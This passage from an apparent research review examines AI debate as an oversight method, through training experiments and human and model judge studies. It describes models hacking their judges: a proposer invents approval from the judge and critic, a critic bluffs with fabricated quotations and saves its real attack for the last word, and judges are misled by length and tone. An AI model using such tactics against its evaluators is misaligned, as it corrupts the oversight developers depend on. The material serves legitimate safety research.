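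One solution-only transcript shows how the judge failed. In the problem, a boss puts letters 1 through 9, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon, which gives 128. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done. The correct count is 704.

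Alice followed her solution with a long invented passage in which "Bob" found no flaws and the judge found her logic sound. The real judge accepted the answer. A real Bob could have refuted it by naming one order that Alice had missed, such as 7, 9, 6. Alice was impersonating the judge or Bob in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through solution-only training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

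With a real critic, these impersonations did not appear late in training, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, she had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. Her answer required a sum of three ratios to equal about 3.62. Bob objected, in fewer than 100 words, that no real numbers produce that value under the problem's conditions. The judge worked out that the three ratios would have to be equal, which would make their sum exactly 3, and ruled against Alice. The theory of debate relies on critics using contradiction this way, to show the judge where to check.

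The team also matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%, with no clear sign that they were cycling through the same strategies. Barnes and colleagues had feared this kind of instability in debates with cross-examination, which this experiment didn't use.

### Why persuasion spreads faster than mathematics

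The DeepMind team repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. When the reward was based on the true answers, Alice's reward on new problems fell far below her reward on the ones she had practised. This gap was much smaller when the judge set the reward, so skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics.

A likely reason is that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem. Alice needs different mathematics for a question about letters than for one about ratios, but made-up approval from the judge works equally well on both. This makes a few hackable problems more dangerous than their share of the training data suggests.

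Two simpler remedies did worse than the ordinary solution-only protocol. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the one it rated higher, but Alice hacked this judge faster because it preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. In the other, Alice had to write her solution in short numbered steps. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the formatting took effort away from the mathematics. An independent objection seems to help, unlike a second solution or a tidier presentation.

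### When a rebuttal helped

With the normal judge, adding Alice's rebuttal did not help in preliminary runs. The judge already performed well with the critique alone, so there was little for a rebuttal to fix. This agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found when they removed the replies from debates between untrained models.

The result changed when the team weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge probably could not solve the problems itself. It performed best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with the critique alone, and worst with neither. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge, a critique and a rebuttal made Alice nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and only a critique.

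The transcripts suggest that the improvement came less from the quality of the arguments than from the judge, which focused more on the mathematics after reading both sides. With the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution, claimed that she had misread the problem, and put his accusations in bold and capital letters. His valid objections were mostly about simple copying mistakes. In her rebuttals, Alice also used bold and capital letters and attacked Bob in turn.

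Some of the rebuttal's value may therefore have come from countering Bob's bluffs. If so, a program could provide that part more simply by checking Bob's quotations against Alice's solution, much as Khan and colleagues checked quotations from their stories. The DeepMind team did not try this. Turning off a model's reasoning also only roughly imitates the problem debate is meant to solve, in which the judge may reason carefully but the debaters are far more capable.

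### Word limits and what they cost

The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long responses. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post about the study. The team expects debate training to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

All three limits worked, with similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy remained stable. The limits applied only to what the judge could read, so Bob could still reason privately at any length. However, a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain. Bob may then do better to attack something simpler, and the judge may accept a wrong answer because the real objection didn't fit.

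One version of Bob's prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another asked for the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training, but after enough training he almost never did with either prompt. With the normal judge, he pointed out skipped steps or complained about the wording of the problem, for example that it didn't specify real or complex numbers. Such complaints sometimes won him a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

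The same pressure also overrode bad instructions. When the team told Alice to hide a mistake and give a wrong answer, her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to a similar peak because being right was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, and it doesn't cover exploration hacking, which the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues leaves unsolved.

In its post, the team defends using a dishonest critic. It compares Bob to a defence attorney, who argues the client's case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is innocent. Developers keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob may lie as long as this leads Alice to better answers.

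The defence works only if Bob's attacks hurt wrong answers more than right ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones before Bob learns to bluff, and 20% and 5% afterwards. The judge now rejects far more right answers, but Alice still does better by being right. Her advantage from being right shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15, so she learns from a weaker signal. If Bob's bluffs defeated every answer, she would learn nothing.

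### Accuracy that rises while the judge fails

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) observed this situation in a smaller experiment in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B on the harder questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, with either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or another Qwen3-30B as the judge. In the shorter debate, the critic replied once to the proposed solution. The longer one added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final response from the critic. They compared both debates with a solution-only protocol and with training on true answers.

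The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the weak judge, its final accuracy under both kinds of debate was between the results of the solution-only protocol and those of training on true answers. With the stronger judge, the protocols gave similar results, probably because that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

But in the longer debates with the weak judge, the verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, for example by complaining that it was not a complete proof.

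The critic also found a way to make the rebuttal useless. In its first speech, it said that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to answer. It then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" and say it happened because the critic had the last word and no incentive to be honest. Possible fixes include penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, and having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. The researchers don't know whether such fixes would make the protocol robust or whether subtler tricks would replace this one.

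The proposer could still improve because the training algorithm compared eight debates for each problem and subtracted the eight proposers' average reward from each one's reward. If the critic makes the judge equally harsh towards all eight, the subtraction removes the effect, and the proposer still learns from any remaining difference in reward between right and wrong solutions.

Wells and colleagues describe their results as signs of life and warn against reading much into them. They report results from one random seed, worked harder on the debate prompts than on the solution-only prompts, and did not test which parts of the debate helped.

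### Why the two experiments differ

The DeepMind study reports that debate protects the judge, while Wells and colleagues saw the judge get worse. The DeepMind team attributes this difference mainly to the choice of problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge most of the solutions, which the team thinks is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind experiment used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the model's parameters during training.

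This explanation has some merit, because an honest critic has a good case only when the solution is wrong. If 95% of solutions are right, an honest critic can win at most about 5% of debates, so nearly all further wins have to come from misleading the judge. With harder problems, the critic can find more real mistakes. A critic with little room to reason may also miss mistakes and fall back on rhetoric.

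But this can't be the whole explanation, because even with unlimited private reasoning, DeepMind's critic hacked the judge on the harder problems until the team limited the length of its speeches. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per speech, which is more than 500 words and several times the longest limit in the DeepMind study. Their longer debate also gave the critic the last word, whereas Alice speaks last in DeepMind's rebuttal protocol, so Bob can't save his real attack until she has finished. And Llama 3.1 8B was probably much easier to mislead than DeepMind's usual judge, which reasoned at length before each verdict.

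Word limits and a more careful judge therefore probably explain at least as much of the difference as the choice of problems does. Neither team has reported a direct test, which would run the DeepMind protocol on MATH or the back-stabbing critic's protocol with a 150-word limit.

### Does the critic need to learn?

In a zero-sum debate, Bob is supposed to get better at finding mistakes as Alice gets better at hiding them. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, Arcadia Alignment, 2026) tested whether this adversarial improvement matters. As a substitute for training that takes less compute, the researchers had a model write many versions of each speech and selected the versions that did best with the judge.

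For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then gave a probability that the solution was correct. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best) by the judge's score, and the proposer submits the best of n random draws, the chance of submitting the solution with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

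With 50 solutions, the one the judge scores highest has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Selection for the critic works the same way, but favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. Gould and colleagues can therefore increase the selection pressure on one side without changing it on the other.

The experiments used 28 problems that Sonnet usually failed, drawn from programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean proof language. When the judge alone selected the programs, stronger selection made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on ARC but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs. Tests that gave the proposer as much extra writing space as the debate used showed that the space did not explain the gains on programming and ARC. On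 Lean, the extra space helped more than debate did.

Selecting better critiques and rebuttals barely changed the proposer's average accuracy. An ordinary prompted critic was enough on most problems, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from selection. In a follow-up analysis in the discussion of the post, extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over all of them, which reduced noise. Picking the most damaging critique helped little, except in programming debates with rebuttals.

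The effect varied between problems. On five of the ten programming problems, selection helped because the better critiques included an input on which the program failed. One of these programs used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. In a weak critique, the model calculated an average of 6 steps for a tree with two branches of length one and noted that this matched the formula. The judge stayed 59% confident in the program. In a stronger critique, the model calculated 4 steps for the same tree, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

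The true average is 5. The stronger critique was right that the input shows the formula is wrong, but its own calculation was also wrong. The judge had to answer in a single word and had little chance to notice the error. Selection rewards critiques for persuading the judge, and even a persuasive critique of a wrong answer may contain a false claim.

The DeepMind team, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that training Alice against a fixed critic worked no better than the solution-only protocol, so it considers training Bob alongside her essential. Both findings may hold, because choosing the best of 10 solutions applies far less optimization pressure than a full training run. Choosing this way also treats each problem separately, so it can't produce a habit like Alice's imaginary approval, which works on every problem. A fixed critic might be enough at first and then fail once Alice learns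 to get past it. No published experiment compares fixed and trained critics with the same models over a full training run.

The judge can limit how much training helps a critic. The DeepMind team trained Bob separately, using true answers and a fixed version of Alice. He learned to classify solutions well when the reward depended on his own verdict about her solution, but improved only slowly when it depended on convincing the judge of the true verdict. Bob could therefore often learn which answers were wrong without learning to convince the judge. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its initial judgment.

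Changing the protocol may not help either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### What mathematics can show about other questions

All of these training experiments used tasks with known answers, but developers would need debate mainly for tasks whose answers aren't known. The DeepMind experiment simulates that situation by keeping the true answers out of the debate rewards. Researchers could measure the hacking because the math problems had known answers, but debate protected against it without anyone needing to know those answers during training.

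The result may still have depended on the judge being good at mathematics. The normal judge could solve two thirds of the problems alone and could check Bob's objections by calculation. If Bob objected instead that a research plan was too narrow, the judge could not check this by calculation and might struggle to tell a confident bluff from a sound criticism. The weakened judge, which gives some idea of what happens when checking is harder, believed Bob's bluffs more readily, and its verdicts deteriorated sooner.

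Mathematics is harder in one respect. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. Even after Bob exposed a flaw, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to reach a verdict. On tasks where developers want to assess the reasoning itself, one exposed flaw could bring the judge closer to a verdict.

The failures are more likely to carry over to other tasks than the successes. Critics would probably learn to write long critiques, use emotional language and save attacks for the last speech on other tasks too, because none of these tactics is specific to mathematics. Gould and colleagues similarly argue that if debate training can't improve accuracy on checkable tasks, it almost certainly won't on harder ones. Success on checkable tasks is necessary, but it isn't enough to show that debate training works on harder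 ones.

For tasks without known answers, the DeepMind team suggests training small models with a small judge and using a more powerful model to measure the results. That would detect hacking that the stronger model can recognize but would miss any weakness the two judges share, such as a preference for long answers. Forecasting questions, which Wells and colleagues mention as a possible dataset, avoid this problem. Nobody can look up the answer during the debate, so the judge has to weigh the arguments, and researchers can score the forecasts once the events happen.

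## Studies of judges who face conflicting claims

In the training experiments, debaters learned to exploit the weaknesses of a fixed judge, but other researchers have kept the debaters fixed and varied the judge. In a study published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues, led from the University of Buenos Aires, recorded what human and language-model judges believed before and after a debate. Comparing these beliefs shows how often a debate corrects a judge who starts out wrong or misleads one who starts out right.

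### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, with ten pairs in each of ten fields such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Each field also has a true general belief and a false one, and the false claims fit the false belief. For supersonic aircraft, the false belief is that nobody has built one that flies reliably. In one pair, the true claim is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false claim is that the government funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Someone who holds the false belief will probably choose the false claim.

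Two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds. Each instance wrote up to 100 words per round without seeing its opponent's statement for that round. The debaters had no hidden text to quote, so their advantage over the judge was broader knowledge. In the supersonic debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other responded to the idea of a ban by writing, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

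The researchers ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, none of them chosen for expertise. Each person picked one of the two general beliefs, then one of the two specific claims, and rated their confidence. They answered again after reading one debate. About half of the people held the false general belief. In the consultancy experiment, one instance of Claude defended an assigned claim and answered the person's questions over three rounds.

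| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 92 | 80 |
| Right at the start | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right at the end | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 58, rising to 68 | 57, rising to 73 |

The rise after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), while the small fall after consultancy isn't.

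### Why the starting accuracy matters

A judge who guesses between two claims is right half the time. The debate group started well below that, largely because people with the false general belief were right only 20% of the time. If the debates had merely made everyone doubt their first answer and guess again, accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise would be a little more than half of the reported gain. The final accuracy of 57.6% is 53 right answers out of 92, and 92 people who all guessed would have about a 9% chance of getting 53 or more right.

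The changes of mind are better evidence that the debates helped people find the truth. After a debate, 35% of the people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and only 11% of those who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. If people had just guessed again, these two rates would have been about equal. After consultancy they were about equal, at 41% and 44%, as would be expected if people followed an adviser who defended the wrong claim half the time. Yet consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did.

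The comparison between debate and consultancy is less certain. The consultancy group started ten points higher, and 40% of its members held the false general belief, compared with 49% of the debate group. At the end, the debate group was nine points ahead. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Carro and colleagues report a significant change within the debate group, which does not establish a significant difference between the groups.

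People with the false general belief gained most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while accuracy among those with the true belief rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change is statistically significant by itself. The first group still did worse than guessing after the debates, so the debates seem to have weakened the false belief without replacing it in most cases.

In another experiment, 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim in the same field. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related claims, because the final accuracy is close to that of people who answered about the debated claim. But 58.4% isn't significantly better than guessing, and the margin of error on the difference between the two experiments is about 14 percentage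 points either way.

The researchers wrote the claims themselves from sources such as NASA's website, and no specialists checked them. Some are open to interpretation. For example, one of the general beliefs treated as true is that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Beliefs that people hold strongly

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. They screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views about the disease and 34 with sceptical ones. These 68 people judged 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. In debates, one instance of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. They argued over three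 rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question either. In consultancies, a single instance argued for an assigned side.

| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues describe debate as improving accuracy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. These figures compare judges' final accuracy after debate with their final accuracy after consultancy, in which they hear from a single adviser. Relative to their starting accuracy, both groups improved by about seven points with debate. The two figures differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

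Advisers did the most damage when they wrongly contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer. Only 49% of these judges kept that answer (40% of mainstream judges and 61% of sceptical ones). Overall, mainstream judges switched from the right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

In both studies, debate did little better than consultancy at correcting people who were wrong, but it prevented many of the changes from right to wrong. In the Buenos Aires study, people who started wrong corrected themselves slightly more often with a consultant (41%) than with a debate (35%). Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference in corrections at any level of initial confidence, but significantly fewer harmful changes with debate at every level. An opponent therefore seems to protect people from bad advice more than it improves good advice. Part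 of debate's advantage arises because consultancy is an easy baseline to beat.

Judges in debates still corrected only 33% of the wrong answers they had held with high confidence (above 70 on a scale of 100), compared with 62% of those they had held with low confidence (40 or below).

Debate also made judges' confidence more informative. On the squared-error measure that Jiang and colleagues applied to their models, where lower is better, judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

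The 896 judgments came from 68 people, but several of the reported tests treat them as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having each person judge one debate. But neither study included double consultancy or a debate without replies, so we can't tell from either whether the debaters' replies to each other helped.

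### Model judges and assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to eight language models and collected more than 75,000 decisions from them. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly without a debate, which is the opposite of the problem in the human experiment. A judge that starts at 93% accuracy can improve by at most seven percentage points.

The researchers therefore also gave the models starting beliefs. In the main version, they used the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, to assign the judge either the true or the false general belief. A judge of each kind evaluated every debate. The table shows accuracy before and after the debate.

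| Judge | No assigned belief | True belief assigned | False belief assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
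| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 81.0% → 70.0% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 81.5% → 74.1% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 77.0% → 62.0% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma got significantly worse. With assigned beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly on average. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards their assigned beliefs, so debate helped them when the belief was true and hurt them when it was false.

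For most of the larger models, starting accuracy averaged across the two assigned beliefs is close to 50%, similar to the human average. But the models' average combines judges that are nearly always right with judges that are nearly always wrong, whereas a person with 50% accuracy is often unsure. The system prompt also told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a judge that kept the false answer may have been following the instruction to answer from that perspective. The results with assigned beliefs are therefore weak evidence about how a model would treat its own errors.

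The researchers also tried to change the three small models' beliefs more directly, by adjusting the models' internal activity to resemble that of a persona, such as a physicist or someone with a fear of flying. With this method alone, 58% of the models' starting answers matched the intended belief, compared with 76% with the system prompt and 79% with a combination of methods. Debate didn't significantly improve the small models' accuracy under any of these methods.

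Debates made Claude Sonnet 4's answers more extreme, but a consultant made them less so. With a consultant, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it had the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it had the false one, apparently because it gave some weight to whatever the consultant argued. Debates may have had the opposite effect because they always include an argument for the judge's existing belief.

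A simpler fault, a bias towards the side read first, explains much of the small models' decline. Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when it read the true side first and 42% when it read it second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. The team's 2025 study of sequential debates found a bias towards the second speaker, so the direction seems to depend on the judge and the format. Showing both orders keeps the bias from favouring either side on average, but individual verdicts remain unreliable.

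Rahman and colleagues report much better results with personas. Their AI judges imitated people with particular demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. Rahman and colleagues suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. However, a judge that faithfully imitated a person should also have made that person's mistakes, so the higher score suggests that the models kept using knowledge those people lacked. Carro and colleagues similarly suspect that the assigned beliefs overrode the models' knowledge to different degrees in the two studies.

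### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as a system becomes more capable than its overseer. They estimated each model's general ability from its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of comparisons between the two.

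The researchers paired 13 models as judges and debaters, using 20 questions from each of four datasets. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. If a question was about an article, the judge couldn't see the article. A right verdict counted as a win for the judge, and a wrong one as a win for the debaters. The researchers used these results to rate each model separately as a judge and as a debater.

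On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at getting judges to reach wrong verdicts. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat, because debaters on both sides improve together. Khan and colleagues' result was more favourable, since more persuasive debaters made their judge more accurate.

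Engels and colleagues then estimated how well oversight would work across a 400-point gap. In their plan, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, and they chose the number of steps that made this most likely. They estimate a success rate of 51.7% for debate, compared with 13.5% for a game about finding a hidden traitor, 10.0% for detecting backdoors in programs and 9.4% for a simulated attempt by an AI to escape.

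Debate looks much better than the alternatives only because its judge chooses between two answers. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, while an overseer acting at random in the other games would almost never win. Compared with guessing, the estimated benefit of debate at this gap is less than two percentage points. That estimate is an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

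The estimate also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. If both wanted the judge to reach a false verdict, greater skill on one side would no longer cancel out greater skill on the other, and the debaters' flat ratings would not be reassuring. Engels and colleagues set aside both this case and the possibility that models argue better for some positions than others, regardless of which are true.

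To explain their results, Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 was perhaps too close to the debaters, and the small models were too weak. But the human judges improved even though the researchers placed them among the judges furthest behind the debaters, so a single scale of ability can't explain the results. It probably mattered more that the people couldn't answer the questions beforehand, while the larger models mostly could and the small ones often favoured the argument presented first.

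### Errors that debaters can aim for

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata examine debates that break a question into smaller and smaller claims. They argue, according to Carro and colleagues' summary, that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. In a 2025 list of research questions for UK AISI, Irving had also suggested using several judges.

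A jury helps only if its members make different errors. Suppose each judge is wrong about 100 of 1,000 possible claims. If the judges' errors are unrelated, a majority of three will be wrong about roughly 28 claims, and a majority of seven about 3. If all the judges are wrong about the same 100 claims, the majority will be wrong about those 100, however many judges there are.

Even three claims may be too many if a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards one of them. Voudouris and colleagues therefore argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claim a debater could bring, so a low average error rate isn't enough. Diversity makes such claims harder to find but doesn't guarantee that none exist.

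After their experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three to compare a simple majority vote with one weighted by each judge's confidence. All three members of a group had read the same debate and had not yet discussed it.

| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

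Accuracy rose by 19.4 points with both methods, compared with 13 points for individuals among these 216 people. Majority voting can explain the larger gain because it magnifies any departure from 50%. If three independent judges each go from 45% to 58% accuracy, the accuracy of their majority vote goes from 43% to 62%. For the same reason, a group's majority vote is less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong.

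Weighting by confidence added only 2.8 percentage points, or two groups out of 72, and it had the same two-group advantage before the debate. Weighting can help when more confident people are more often right, which was true of the human judges. Across the debate experiments, 61% of their final answers were right, compared with 74% of those with a confidence of at least 75. The model judges' confidence mostly followed the belief they were assigned. When that belief was false, they were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

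Unlike voting, discussion didn't help people. In one experiment, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite claims. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which isn't statistically significant.

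The best evidence that similar model judges fail together comes from panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. In panels of three, the researchers gave two judges the true belief and the third the false one, or the reverse. After a debate, the majority vote was right 95% of the time when most judges had the true belief and 12% of the time when most had the false one. Panels of seven, split four to three, were right 92% and 21% of the time, respectively, so enlarging the panel did little to overcome the shared error. Because the researchers planted that error, the experiment can't show how often copies of a model share errors of their own.

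Making identical judges agree was worse than letting them vote. When three copies of the same judge had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. Other researchers have found similar conformity when models try to settle disputes.

Carro and colleagues formed mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models and gave each judge its own demographic persona. Discussion without a required consensus raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the identical panels, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often (16.5% of the time) than they adopted one (8.6%). In the mixed panels, they adopted a right answer more often (27.8%) than they gave one up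 (11.1%).

The improvement could come from the different models, the personas or both, because the researchers changed them together. They also didn't test mixed panels that vote without discussion, which would be the most direct test of a diverse jury. Because each debater had to defend a fixed claim, none could search for the claims that would mislead most of a panel.
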